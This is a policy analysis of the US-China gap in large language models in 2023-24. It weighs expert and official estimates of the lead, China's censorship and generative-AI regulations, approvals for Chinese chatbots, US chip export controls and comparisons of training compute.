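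Russell knew the field and had fresh first-hand impressions, which makes his testimony better evidence than the anonymous estimates. He also told the hearing that Congress would have to create an AI agency, and a weak Chinese competitor makes that easier to accept. But he gave no figure in years, and "slightly overstated" is a mild correction. Bengio answered the question by talking about America's allies, and Blumenthal moved on without putting it to Amodei. Amodei had assumed an American lead in his opening statement, which appears in Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) for Tech Policy Press. He wanted Congress to secure the chip supply to preserve that lead, but he did not say how big it was.

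Ding told the Senate Intelligence Committee on 19 September that there was "still a large gap". According to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) of the hearing, he said that ChatGPT still beat its Chinese rivals on leaderboards that compared the two countries' models using Chinese prompts. This was a fair summary of the spring's tests, although the makers of BatGPT had claimed in July to have passed ChatGPT on one of them.

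Most of Ding's testimony was about the difference between a country's innovation capacity, its ability to produce breakthroughs first, and its diffusion capacity, its ability to spread new technology through the whole economy. He argued that diffusion capacity matters more for economic growth and that China is much weaker at it, and he gave several comparisons in his written testimony to support this.

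| Measure | Year of data | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities with a researcher who has published at a leading AI conference | 2020–21 | 159 | 29 |
| World rank for access to and use of information technology | 2017 | 16th | 83rd |
| Firms using cloud computing | 2018 | over 85% | less than half the US rate |
| Average world rank on indicators of innovation | 2020 | 11.9 | 13.8 |
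| Average world rank on indicators of diffusion | 2020 | 26.9 | 47.2 |

All of these data are older than ChatGPT, and none of them describes a language model. They support the view that Chinese businesses would be slow to adopt AI, but they don't show whether Chinese laboratories could build it. The two countries were almost level on the table's measure of innovation. Ding's forecast that the American lead "should endure" therefore rested largely on evidence that was not about the models.

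The university count is also less reliable than it looks. In his June interview, Ding recalled that about 100 Chinese and 400 American universities met the standard, which he described in much the same terms. America is far ahead in both counts, but the Chinese totals differ by a factor of three, so they must depend heavily on which conferences and years one includes.

At the end of his opening remarks, Ding praised a 1969 CIA assessment. The agency's analysts had concluded that the United States was widening its technological lead over the Soviet Union because it was better at spreading new technology, at a time when most Americans believed the Soviets were about to overtake them. Ding offered this as a model for assessing China. This was the closest he came in the hearing to suggesting that China was falling further behind, though he did not say so.

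### Raimondo's "couple of years"

Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, gave the nearest thing to an official American estimate at the Reagan National Defense Forum in California on 2 December 2023. "We're a couple of years ahead of China," she said, as quoted in Breaking Defense's *‘Game on’* (2023). "No way are we gonna let them catch up." No other cabinet member or agency head seems to have estimated the lead in years during 2023.

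It isn't clear what Raimondo thought the United States was ahead in. In The Washington Times (2023), the sentence comes just after she boasts of America's lead in semiconductor design. A longer quotation, in Briefly's *US Commerce chief warns against China 'threat'*, shows that she also claimed a lead in artificial intelligence. Martin (2023), in *‘We cannot let China get these chips’*, reported for Bloomberg that she wanted money to stop China from catching up on advanced semiconductors. She listed supercomputing, AI technology and AI chips as the things she wanted to keep from China. She may have meant all of these, or only chips. Either way, her remark is poor evidence about language models.

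She also urged the lawmakers in the audience to raise the budget of her department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the export controls. It was $200 million, the same as ten years earlier. A lead of a couple of years suits such a request because it is worth defending but could be lost. In September, she had sounded less confident about manufacturing. She said "I know that we are vulnerable" because the United States could not yet make leading-edge chips at scale, according to the South China Morning Post's *China’s adoption of AI isn’t as great as Washington fears*. The two remarks are compatible, since American companies design the best AI chips and a Taiwanese company makes them.

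Raimondo didn't give any grounds for her figure in the speech, though she may have had good ones, since a commerce secretary has access to intelligence and to the chip companies' forecasts.

### What Chinese speakers said

In March, China's science minister, Wang Zhigang, told reporters that "China must wait" for results like ChatGPT's. His admission carries more weight than an American official's claim to be ahead, because he had little to gain by making it. But he did not say how long the wait would be.

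Companies had the opposite incentive. Developers selling chatbots or seeking investors wanted to appear level with OpenAI, and the claims Chinese companies made at launches and in technical papers usually suggested that they were. BatGPT's doubtful C-Eval score is the clearest example from 2023.

Joe Tsai, the chairman of the e-commerce company Alibaba, was unusual in conceding a gap in years. In an interview published on 3 April 2024, he told Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, that China was "possibly two years behind" the top American companies. Le (2024) reported the remark in *Chinese firms lag behind US peers in AI development 'by two years'* for the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns. Tsai also thought OpenAI had leapfrogged the rest of the industry.

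The remark changed as other outlets picked it up. Digital Commerce 360 (2024) quoted Tsai as saying "probably two years" and described this as a "slight lead" for America. Sun (2024), in *Chinese Firms Lag Behind U.S. Peers in AI 'By Two Years'*, began with "at least two years". Tsai may have used both "possibly" and "probably" in the conversation, but "at least" turns a guess into a minimum. The remark changed this much in four days even though it was recorded and its speaker was known, so the anonymous estimates of 2023 could easily have changed too.

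Alibaba was training its own language models, so Tsai should have been well informed. He also had a reason to emphasise American chip restrictions, which he said had "definitely affected" the company, because Alibaba had blamed them when it cancelled plans to spin off its cloud business in November 2023. But he probably did not want to exaggerate Alibaba's weakness to the fund, which was a large shareholder. It held almost 2% of the company, worth $3.5 billion at the end of 2023, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *Alibaba co-founder and Chair* (2024).

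If both The Economist's informants and Tsai were right, the gap was two or three years in May 2023 and about two years in April 2024, so it did not appear to widen. American models improved a good deal in those eleven months, so Chinese models must have improved at a similar pace for the lag to stay the same. The estimates are too rough to show whether China was gaining ground, but a rapidly growing American lead should have raised them.

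### The dissenters

Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, was the most prominent person to say that China was close. In an April 2023 interview with Nikkei Asia, he named three organisations "at the absolute forefront": OpenAI with Microsoft, Google, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. He said the leader could change during the year, but "the gap is almost always measured in months, not years", according to DT Next, an Indian news site. JW Insights' *Microsoft president says China’s companies will become close rival of ChatGPT* dates the Nikkei report to 21 April. Toner, Xiao and Ding may have been answering him when they wrote six weeks later that China trailed by "years, not months".

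Smith repeated this view at the Munich Security Conference, where he said that America was only months ahead and added the search company Baidu to the list of rivals. He saw no reason to expect either country to have "a sustainable leadership position", according to GZERO Media, which organised the event with Microsoft. Smith was quite possibly also the Microsoft executive who gave journalists the same list of three leaders in February. If so, the best-known dissent of early 2023 came from one man, much as the case for a long lag came largely from Ding and his co-authors.

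Smith named no model or test to support his claim. His choice of the Beijing Academy is odd, because it was known mainly for the overhyped WuDao 2.0. But Microsoft has a large research laboratory in China, and its researchers there had worked on models with Chinese universities, so Smith could have known things that outsiders did not. A critic in The Dispatch called his warning hypocritical because Microsoft had helped build the Chinese AI he was warning about.

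Self-interest could explain Smith's view, since Microsoft was OpenAI's biggest investor and a rival only months behind is a good argument against slowing down. *Microsoft president* (Capelouto, 2023) reports that on 12 April, when Elon Musk and others were calling for a six-month pause in AI research, Smith said he didn't see people stopping. Yet on 25 May Microsoft asked for a new federal agency to regulate advanced models, according to *Microsoft* (Kahn, 2023). Smith evidently did not think a small lead ruled out regulation, although rules can also suit a company that is already ahead.

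Alexandr Wang, the head of Scale AI, made a weaker claim. In May 2023 he said that the United States was in "a relatively precarious position" and had to move fastest on the technology. He was warning that America could lose its lead, but he did not estimate how large the lead was or how good any Chinese model had become. Wang's company sold data and related services to American AI laboratories and to the US military, so it stood to gain if they hurried. Sam Altman's warning that month, often quoted beside Wang's, was about the effects of regulation.

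In 2023 people quoted Eric Schmidt's remark that China was "not busy stopping things because of regulation", but he made it in 2021, before ChatGPT. He chaired the National Security Commission on AI, whose final report cited China's share of breakthrough papers and its investment in start-ups as signs that it could overtake the United States. In his testimony, Ding criticised a 2020 paper by Schmidt and the political scientist Graham Allison, among others, for relying on the sheer number of Chinese computer science graduates. A country needs papers, money and graduates to build good models, and they had looked like a reasonable guide to its strength in AI in 2021, when there were fewer models to compare directly.

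William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang made the most thorough reply to the Foreign Affairs article, in written comments for one of the Senate's AI Insight Forums on 6 December 2023. Both had worked for the CIA on collecting Chinese scientific material and were now Toner's colleagues at CSET. In *Risk, alignment, and guarding against doomsday scenarios* (Hannas and Chang 2023), they accepted that it was reasonable to think America was far enough ahead to slow down for a while. But they objected that nobody could tell how long the lead would last, because "we lack the means to know".

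They gave four reasons for doubt. China was following quickly. It didn't need the best models to profit from AI, since it was good at building applications. It could obtain foreign technology legally or illegally. And it was funding other routes to general intelligence in case language models proved a dead end. To support the points about applications and foreign technology, they cited Kai-Fu Lee, the author of *AI Superpowers*, who had launched a Chinese model called Yi that year using the architecture of Meta's LLaMA. Hannas made a similar argument to the House Judiciary Committee, where he spoke of China's "alleged lag" in language models.

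Only the first of the four reasons concerns the size of the gap, and the evidence for it was old. Hannas and Chang relied on a July 2022 CSET study, which counted parameters, and on Ding and Xiao's conclusion that top Chinese models were "not far behind" the West. They dated Ding and Xiao's survey to July 2023, which would make it newer than the Foreign Affairs article, but their own footnote dates it to 21 April, so they were in effect using an assessment Ding made in the spring against one he made in the summer.

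Hannas and Chang were more persuasive about American ignorance of Chinese science. They estimated that the United States probably had fewer than 100 analysts who could follow it in the original language, while China employed some 100,000 people to track foreign science and technology. They had an interest in making this argument, because Hannas had been calling for a national centre to do this work since 2020. But a shortage of such analysts would help explain how a few unnamed researchers' estimate became the standard figure.

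## Censorship and China's rules for generative AI

The exam scores did not show why Chinese models lagged, and the anonymous researchers could not explain it. Censorship was a popular explanation, since a chatbot that will talk about anything causes problems in a country with many forbidden subjects. This explanation includes four claims. Censorship may leave developers with less and worse text to train on. It may make chatbots less useful, because the methods for keeping them off forbidden subjects are crude. Legal checks may delay their release. Companies may also hold back because they fear punishment.

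### How censorship could weaken a model

Stephen Roach argued most directly that censorship limits the text available to train Chinese models. In his South China Morning Post column, he called information the "raw fuel" of language models and concluded that censorship left China with small models. He cited a 2022 survey of internet freedom by the American organisation Freedom House, which ranked China last among 70 countries. China scored 2 points out of 35 on limits to online content, against an average of 20. Roach conceded that nobody could measure the effect of censorship precisely.

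The Freedom House score describes what people in China can read online, not what developers can train on. Chinese developers could also use English text, as Tsinghua did for GLM-130B, and Chinese text is scarce online for every developer, including American ones. Roach mentioned a test by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, in which ChatGPT-3.5 gave far more false information in Chinese than in English. Because ChatGPT-3.5 is an American model, this result hardly supports the view that Chinese laboratories suffer more.

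The argument that censorship makes chatbots less useful came mainly from Toner, Xiao and Ding. Even a model's developers don't understand its inner workings well, so they cannot remove one subject without affecting related ones. They must choose between a chatbot that sometimes says something politically forbidden and one that refuses too many harmless questions. In China a mistake could have severe consequences, so companies choose the cautious version. A Chinese chief executive joked to Xiao that Chinese models could not even count to ten, because eight and nine recall 1989, the year of the Tiananmen Square protests. Some users of XiaoIce, a chatbot spun out of Microsoft, told the three that it had become less capable over time.

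How much censorship burdens a developer depends on which controls it uses. *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots*, an article by Yu in the newsletter ChinaTalk, describes two that Chinese developers probably combine. A keyword filter checks the user's question and the model's reply for sensitive words, such as the names of Party leaders, and makes the user restart the conversation if it finds one. The security company Qihoo 360 showed its own filter when it launched a model in June 2023. The other control is alignment training, in which developers train the model further until it prefers acceptable answers.

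A filter does not change the model's parameters, so it cannot make the model worse at mathematics, though it can make the product frustrating to use. It can also interfere with testing, as it did when MiniMax's service withdrew replies during C-Eval. Alignment training does change the parameters and could in principle damage abilities unrelated to politics. But American developers also train their models to avoid dangerous or offensive answers, so any disadvantage Chinese models have from alignment training comes only from the added political training.

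Fear of punishment is the hardest to measure. *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, 2024) gives an example that predates the chatbots. In April 2018 Chinese app stores temporarily removed Toutiao, a news app owned by ByteDance, because it had circulated inappropriate content. ByteDance blamed its algorithms, which recommended items by popularity and users' tastes, regardless of their content. The authorities made the company add human oversight and bring its content into line with socialist values. From 2020 to 2022 the government punished one technology company after another, which frightened off investors. A chatbot is riskier for its owner than a news feed because it writes something new for each user, and nobody can review all of it in advance.

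### The January 2023 rules

China's rules already covered chatbots before it wrote any specifically for them. On 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, regulators issued rules on "deep synthesis", their term for content that algorithms generate or alter. The rules, which took effect on 10 January 2023, mainly targeted deepfakes, but their definition of deep synthesis also includes software that writes text or answers questions, according to the English copy of the *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) in AGORA, a public archive of AI laws.

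Toner, Xiao and Ding singled out the duty to "dispel rumors", which they took to mean that a company would be in trouble if its product generated opinions against the Party line. Article 11 is worded a little more narrowly. If a provider discovers that someone has used its service to make or spread false information, it must promptly correct the rumour, keep records and report the matter. The duty therefore doesn't require a company to vouch for every sentence its product generates.

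Other articles probably affected daily work more. Article 10 requires providers to review users' inputs and the system's outputs, by technical or manual means, and to keep a database of features for recognising illegal content. A keyword filter is an obvious way to comply. Article 9 requires providers to verify users' real identities, and Article 20 requires a security assessment before a company launches a new product or function that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Chinese companies therefore faced content checks and a security assessment whatever happened to the April draft.

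### From the April draft to the July measures

The Cyberspace Administration published its draft on 11 April 2023 and took comments until 10 May. The final text is dated 10 July and took effect on 15 August. *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (Huang, Toner and colleagues, 2023) is an English translation of the draft, made for a Stanford project, and AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) is an English version of the final rules.

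| Subject | April draft | July measures |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | development and use of generative AI, and services to the public | services to the public only |
| Political content | must reflect socialist core values; list of forbidden content | much the same, with harm to the nation's image added |
| Answers | must be "true and accurate" | "effective measures" to increase accuracy and reliability |
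| Training data | provider must be able to ensure truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity | "effective measures" to increase them |
| After a forbidden answer | prevent a repeat within three months, by retraining or similar means | stop and remove it promptly, correct the model, report it |
| Security assessment | all services to the public | services that could influence opinion or mobilise people |
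| Users' real identity | required | no mention |
| Penalties | fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan; suspension or termination | no fine of its own; suspension |

The requirements for truth and accuracy were the most troublesome for developers, because language models learn from huge amounts of unchecked web text and sometimes invent facts. Under the April draft, a single false answer could have put a company in breach, but the July text gave companies a defence if they had taken sensible precautions. In *China’s Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, Sun and Zeng called this a shift from judging outcomes to judging conduct, and thought the original training data requirement was practically impossible to meet.

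The exemption for work that doesn't reach the public mattered almost as much. Cai and Zhu (2023), in *Comparative analysis of the Interim Administrative Provisions on the Generative Artificial Intelligence*, expected it to help companies that used generative AI internally or were still testing a product. Both practise law in Shanghai, where such companies would be their clients. According to Sun and Zeng, an expert opinion on the regulator's WeChat account also endorsed businesses supplying the technology to other businesses.

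It is less clear how much research the draft would have covered. In the English translation, it applies to "the research, development, and use" of generative AI products and, separately, to public services. The Chinese sentence could also mean that it covers development and use only where the product serves the public. The July text removed this ambiguity. Under either reading, the draft's training data requirements would have affected how developers built any model meant for the public.

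Some of the apparent concessions were small. The maximum fine was about $13,920, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2023), a small sum for Baidu. The more serious threat was the power to suspend a service, which the regulators kept, along with the penalties in older laws such as the Cybersecurity Law. They removed the duty to check users' identities from the text, but the January rules still contained one. The Library of Congress also reported that the regulators had removed providers' responsibility for the legality of their training data, yet Article 7 of the final measures still requires providers to use data and foundation models from lawful sources.

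The regulators tightened a few provisions. Sun and Zeng read Article 19 as letting inspectors demand the training data and algorithms themselves, while the draft had required only descriptions. The final rules also apply the political restrictions to users as well as providers, and Article 20 lets the Cyberspace Administration have foreign services blocked if they break Chinese law.

The ban on political content changed little between April and August. The regulators dropped a phrase about content that might upset the "economic order" but kept the bans on subversion, separatism and threats to social stability. The argument that censorship would ruin Chinese chatbots by putting so many topics off limits therefore remained as strong as before.

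The change undercuts an argument in the best-known assessments. Roach quoted the April draft as evidence that official control would shrink what Chinese chatbots could produce. Toner, Xiao and Ding, writing on 2 June, warned that having to verify the truth of training material could be "a serious headache" for developers. They made clear that the rules were a draft, which Toner had helped to translate. But the requirement they singled out was gone within six weeks. Sun and Zeng say the Cyberspace Administration approved the final version internally on 23 May. If that is right, the regulator had settled on the softer text ten days before the article appeared, though outsiders could not have known.

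Sun and Zeng attributed many of the changes to comments from industry and lawyers. Baidu, Xiaomi, SenseTime and three other technology companies were among those who commented. The regulator had published the draft alone, but it issued the final measures with six other agencies, including the ministries for science and industry, whose job is to promote technology. The final text also has three articles that encourage innovation, shared computing resources and public collections of training data.

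Regulators loosened the details of the rules again over the following year. In February 2024 they issued an industry standard that dropped some of the strictest security requirements in its earlier draft, according to The Diplomat's *China Signals a Loosening of Data and AI Governance* (2024). In May a new draft standard left out a clause that would have limited developers to foundation models registered with the authorities. Triolo and Schaefer (2024) pointed out in *China's Generative AI Ecosystem in 2024* that foreign companies were unlikely to register, so the clause could have amounted to a ban on building with models such as Meta's Llama. Such a ban would have hurt the many Chinese developers who relied on Llama.

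The rules may have held Chinese developers back in 2023, but they were becoming lighter from July onwards. So they can help to explain why China was behind, but not why it would fall further behind.

### Approvals

In the first half of 2023 the leading Chinese companies had to wait for permission to offer their language models to the public. MERICS blamed China's late start on heavy regulatory requirements.

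Ernie Bot's wait of about five and a half months was long for such a fast-moving field, but it is a small part of a gap of two or three years. Baidu had the model throughout and could keep improving it, so the wait held back the public more than the company. The wait still hurt Baidu somewhat, because conversations with ordinary people show developers where a chatbot fails. The China Project's *This is the state of generative AI in China* (2023) listed better performance among the benefits of a public release.

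The regulator cleared eight companies within about two weeks of the July measures taking effect, and the reported number had reached eleven by 4 September, according to Sun and Zeng. The China Project heard of "a dozen or so", but found no official announcement and could not tell how the regulator had informed the companies.

Later counts are hard to reconcile. In early 2024, Yu counted 40 approved models and applications, including 14 from January. On 28 March the Cyberspace Administration released a list of 117, according to The Diplomat, and MERICS gives the same figure without a date. It's more likely that outsiders had missed many unannounced approvals than that the regulator had approved dozens of models within a few weeks. Even in June, Triolo and Schaefer believed that no formal list of all the licensed models existed. They also reported that the regulator had licensed 1,432 public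 applications built on AI.

By the spring of 2024, the approval system was not keeping many Chinese models off the market. The list doesn't show how many companies the regulator turned away, how long approval took or what the approved companies had to change. Companies could also avoid needing approval by selling only to businesses, because the July measures did not cover those sales. The China Project expected developers to concentrate on this market, partly because it raised fewer content problems.

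The regulator was much harsher with foreign chatbots. Zhang reported that by February 2023 Chinese authorities had told Tencent and Ant Group not to offer ChatGPT on their platforms. In August Apple removed more than a hundred chatbot apps from its Chinese store ahead of the new rules. OpenAI did not accept registrations from China either, although traders on the shopping site Taobao sold ChatGPT logins. Baidu and its domestic rivals therefore faced little foreign competition at home.

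### Asking chatbots about politics

The journalists' trials of Ernie Bot confirmed only that a Chinese chatbot would avoid political questions, as expected. They could not show whether this avoidance made it worse at other tasks. Ernie Bot also struggled with basic maths, a subject the censors have no reason to restrict.

Yu's comparison went further by testing more and less censored versions of the same models. The developers of Alibaba's Qianwen, Baichuan, DeepSeek and Yi had uploaded versions to Hugging Face, a model-sharing site that China blocks, and Yu tested these alongside the versions on Chinese platforms. Yi had no widely available Chinese version, so Yu could test it only on Hugging Face. Yu asked the models to agree or disagree with seven statements from a survey of Chinese political attitudes and to answer a few open questions in English and Chinese. GPT-4 also answered the open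 questions, for comparison.

Censorship visibly affected the models' responses to the statements. In response to the statement that the government should not punish people for mocking national leaders, Qianwen on Hugging Face defended mockery as free speech, while the version on Alibaba's platform replied that it depended on the type of regime. DeepSeek gave answers close to the Party line on both sites. Hugging Face applies no Chinese keyword filter, so DeepSeek's answers there must have come from its training. Yu noted that DeepSeek had put unusual effort into this, with a team of twenty people writing test cases.

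Censorship did less damage to answers to the open questions, and its effects were less consistent. All four models criticised China's semiconductor policy and made the same points as GPT-4. When Yu asked for a speech that Donald Trump might give about China on his first day in office in 2025, two of the four Hugging Face versions and two of the three Chinese versions refused. Yu's favourite speech came from one of the more censored models, Qianwen on Alibaba's platform. But when Yu asked whether China had the rule of law or rule by law, that version wrote nonsense, including a reference to "the rule of Frosty", while the Hugging Face version gave a sensible answer.

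Yu concluded that strict political training made chatbots less competent on questions close to politics, but that the best Chinese models were close behind ChatGPT on questions that did not trigger censorship. The evidence is thin. Baichuan and Qianwen sometimes reversed their answers when Yu asked again, so some of the differences between versions may be due to chance. The Chinese versions may also have differed from the Hugging Face ones in size or date. Every open question was about politics, so the effect on mathematics, coding or ordinary conversation is untested.

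Measuring how much censorship harms a model's general ability would require two copies of one model that differed only in their political training, both taking the same tests in unrelated subjects. The people who blamed censorship in 2023 had no such experiment to cite. MiniMax's C-Eval results, strong on Mao Zedong Thought and weak in science, suggest that political control was not the main handicap, since one would expect it to do the most damage in politically sensitive subjects. This evidence is weak, because an exam on Mao rewards the official answer, which a censored model should be good at giving. But it does count against blaming censorship for poor physics results.

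### Was enforcement strict?

Angela Huyue Zhang, then a law professor at the University of Hong Kong, thought the critics had misread Chinese regulation. In *Regulators give Chinese AI companies a helping hand*, an October 2023 column in The Strategist, she described the rules as an "enabler" for Chinese companies, at least in the short term. She pointed to the weakened final text and the quick approvals, and saw no reason to think rich technology companies would give up because of some extra cost and uncertainty.

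Her 2024 paper explains why a government would pass rules it did not mean to enforce strictly. She used the legal scholar Richard McAdams's idea that laws have "expressive" power, meaning they can change behaviour by signalling what the state wants and helping people to coordinate, even when punishment is unlikely. On this reading, the July measures gave ordinary Chinese people little protection but signalled to investors, local governments and companies that Beijing wanted the industry to grow.

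Zhang also argued that Beijing had too much at stake to regulate AI strictly. The state invests in AI companies, supplies some of them with data and buys their products, especially face recognition. In 2023, a weak economy and American chip controls made slowing its own companies less attractive. She expected Chinese courts to follow the government's lead and be lenient when AI companies broke the law. American developers, meanwhile, faced lawsuits over copyright, privacy and defamation, and Italy had temporarily stopped OpenAI from operating there.

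The China Project talked to major Chinese developers over several months and similarly reported that they were "plowing ahead" without much concern about regulation. The steady release of new models supports this. The developers' statements still deserve some caution, because executives who need the regulator's approval have good reason not to complain about it to foreign analysts.

Zhang's paper contains some of the best evidence against her argument. She described the assessment before launch as a licensing requirement that no other country had, and cited lawyers who found it stricter than the usual checks on online services. OpenAI needed no licence to launch ChatGPT. American companies therefore had the advantage in 2023 in how soon they could release a chatbot to the public. Zhang's argument is stronger on copyright and privacy, which affect the supply of training data. It is also stronger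 for Baidu or Alibaba than for a start-up without a large compliance department.

*China Walks Perilous AI Tightrope*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CEPA, accepted that enforcement was lax but considered China's balance between control and innovation shaky. It said companies could innovate if they were careful, but the government would step in if they or their products challenged the Party's control. This contradicts Zhang less than it seems to. Beijing could be relaxed about copyright and the accuracy of training data while remaining strict about Xi Jinping. The July measures seem to fit this pattern, since they softened the data clauses but kept the political bans.

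The two sides differ more over how long leniency would last. Zhang herself saw a cycle in Chinese technology policy, according to The Decoder's *China's lax AI regulation is a strategic move to bolster domestic tech*. A relaxed phase lets companies grow, then the government suddenly becomes strict, and later it relaxes again. Alibaba and Tencent went through this when antitrust penalties arrived in 2020. In November 2025 she still held that China's approach was friendlier to business than America's but also more volatile, according to the summary of Zhang (2025) in *Let a Thousand AI Regimes Bloom*.

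In March 2024 Premier Li Qiang promised "a relaxed environment for the development of the AI industry", The Diplomat reported. Companies that remembered 2020 still had reason to be cautious. Much of their caution would not appear in enforcement records, because regulators have nothing to punish when a developer has already made its chatbot refuse a question.

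## Export controls and training compute

The United States was tightening its limits on selling China the chips used to train chatbots while China was softening its own chatbot rules. Some of those who judged China to be behind in 2023 expected the chip limits to widen the gap. This explanation is easier to check than censorship because researchers can count chips and estimate the size of training runs, although most of the useful data came later.

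### What the controls covered

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the export controls on 7 October 2022. BIS (2022), the text published six days later, restricts sales of advanced chips, computers containing them and some chipmaking equipment, and extends the controls on goods for supercomputers.

From 21 October exporters needed a licence to send a chip to China if it reached set limits for both calculation speed and the speed of data exchange with other chips. The law firm Covington (2022) gives the data exchange limit as 600 gigabytes per second. This speed matters because a large language model does not fit on one chip, so developers spread it over hundreds or thousands. These pass partial results to one another throughout training, and slow links leave the chips idle.

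Nvidia's A100 and H100 reached the limits on both calculation speed and the speed of links between chips. A chip needed a licence only if it reached both limits, so Nvidia could keep selling to China by slowing the links alone. Its A800, which appeared within weeks, was an A100 with its link speed cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. The H800, a version of the H100 with slower links, followed in 2023. Chinese companies lost some speed on the largest training runs, where the links matter most, but they could still legally buy chips that calculated about as fast as the originals.

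In October 2023, BIS dropped the limit on data exchange and judged chips by their computing power alone, both in total and relative to their size, which brought the slower A800 and H800 under control. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the new rule took effect on 17 November. It also made exporters notify the government before selling certain chips just below the threshold, and required a licence to sell controlled chips anywhere in the world to companies with headquarters in restricted countries. By then Chinese companies had had about a year to buy the slower chips.

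Neither version of the export controls stopped Chinese companies from renting chips abroad. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes BIS guidance that a business selling computing capacity fell outside the export rules because it was "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". In 2023 a Chinese developer could therefore train a model on H100s in a foreign data centre even though it could not import the chips. It is unclear how much of this happened that year. In January 2025 Dylan Patel of the research company SemiAnalysis said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that ByteDance was a top customer of Oracle and Google. He also said Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, much of it for Chinese companies. That was roughly as much as Meta had worldwide at the beginning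 of 2024.

### Why the effect came late

Export controls stop new purchases but don't prevent companies from using chips they already have. Eight of the 26 models in Ding and Xiao's survey used A100s, and their developers could keep using those chips after October 2022. The controls would limit a company only when it wanted more computing power than it already owned, could buy as A800s, or could rent.

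Training GLM-130B, the Tsinghua model of August 2022, took two months on 96 A100 servers, and developers need more months to prepare the data beforehand and tune the model afterwards. GPT-4 was the American model that set the standard for the 2023 comparisons. OpenAI finished training it in August 2022, before the controls began, and released it in March 2023.

Ernie Bot appeared five months after the controls and the Foreign Affairs article eight months after, while Nvidia was still legally selling the slower chips. Scharre and The China Project reasonably forecast that chips would hold China back more in future, but no Chinese model of 2023 could confirm this. The delay before controls affect released models has probably grown since. Epoch AI found that training time for leading language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, and expected the longest runs to reach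 nine months by around 2027. It argued that training for longer than that is not worth the wait.

### Chips and compute in the April 2023 survey

Ding and Xiao's survey is the best record of what Chinese developers trained on before the controls. The developers of only three of the 26 models explicitly said they had not used Nvidia chips. According to the survey's table, these models are Huawei's PanGu-α and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Zidong Taichu, which used Huawei's Ascend chips, and BaGuaLu, which ran on a Chinese supercomputer with dated 14-nanometre processors. Of the other 23, the survey lists Nvidia hardware for 17, one of which also used Huawei's, and gives no chip maker for six.

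| Model | Release | Chips | Training compute (petaFLOP/s-days) | Relative to GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLUG (Alibaba) | April 2021 | Nvidia A100 | 427 | 12% |
| PanGu-α (Huawei) | April 2021 | 2,048 Huawei Ascend 910 | 796 | 22% |
| Yuan 1.0 (Inspur) | October 2021 | 2,128 chips, maker not stated | 4,095 | 112% |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan (Baidu) | December 2021 | Nvidia V100 and Huawei Ascend 910 | 3,634, or about 490 | 100%, or 13% |
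| GLM-130B (Tsinghua) | August 2022 | 96 Nvidia A100 | about 530 | 15% |

The survey gives two figures for ERNIE 3.0 Titan. Its text repeats an estimate by Baidu's researchers of 3,634 petaFLOP/s-days, or about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, while its table gives 4.2 × 10^22, less than a seventh as much. Baidu's figure is more plausible because it assumes that 2,048 Nvidia V100s ran for 28 days at about half their rated speed, which is realistic, whereas the lower figure would mean they ran at about 7%. Ding and Xiao noted that Baidu had used two kinds of chip, so the table may count only part of the work. Yuan 1.0 matched GPT-3's compute in 2021, and if Baidu's figure is right, ERNIE 3.0 Titan did too.

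Ding and Xiao also gave two examples of models limited by a lack of computing power. Huawei's team stopped training PanGu-α after 40 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), having used far less compute than GPT-3. Alibaba planned to train PLUG on 128 A100s for 120 days but cut this to 35. At the same rate, the full 120 days would have brought PLUG to about 1,460 petaFLOP/s-days, 40% of GPT-3's total.

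Huawei's and Alibaba's models both came out in April 2021, eighteen months before the export controls, so the controls can't have caused either company's chip shortage. Huawei's shortage is partly explained by U.S. restrictions on its purchases since 2019. Alibaba could have bought as many A100s as Nvidia would sell it, and 128 is a small order for a company its size. It seems to have decided that a bigger model was not worth the money. This fits Ding's argument that researchers at Chinese companies had to think about revenue, and it suggests that Chinese developers would have trained smaller models than OpenAI in these years even with unrestricted access to chips.

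### Turning compute into years

Training compute offers a way to check the two-to-three-year estimate, since it grows at a fairly steady rate. The survey's largest run is Yuan 1.0, at 4,095 petaFLOP/s-days, or 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, though the survey's table lists 4.1 × 10^23. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, 50 to 60 times as much.

If the compute of leading models grows fivefold each year, it grows about 56-fold in two and a half years, so a ratio of 50 to 60 corresponds to about 2.5 years of growth. In general, the number of years is the logarithm of the ratio divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth factor. OpenAI's compute rose 67-fold in the 34 months between GPT-3 and GPT-4, a factor of about 4.4 a year, which is roughly consistent with the assumed rate.

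The result falls in the middle of the range that The Economist and Foreign Affairs published, but this may be a coincidence, since nobody who gave the estimate in 2023 said they had calculated it this way. OpenAI has never disclosed GPT-4's compute, and a twofold error in estimating it would move the result by about five months. Yuan 1.0 was also 17 months older than GPT-4. Baidu and MiniMax did not publish the compute behind their 2023 chatbots, and a larger run by either would shorten the lag. But at the growth rate of 2.9 times a year that Epoch AI later measured for China, the same increase in compute would take about 3.8 years.

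Training compute can make a laboratory look closer to the frontier than it is, so even an exact measure of the lag in compute need not match the lag in capability. Inspur used more compute to train Yuan 1.0 than OpenAI used for GPT-3, but it had no equivalent of ChatGPT. OpenAI had improved its model with human ratings, which took very little extra compute.

Comparing training compute can make a follower look further behind than it is. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation, and a laboratory that trains later can use the methods published in the meantime. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that only about 10% went on the final training runs of released models. Much of the rest went on experiments, and a competitor who learns the results doesn't have to repeat them all.

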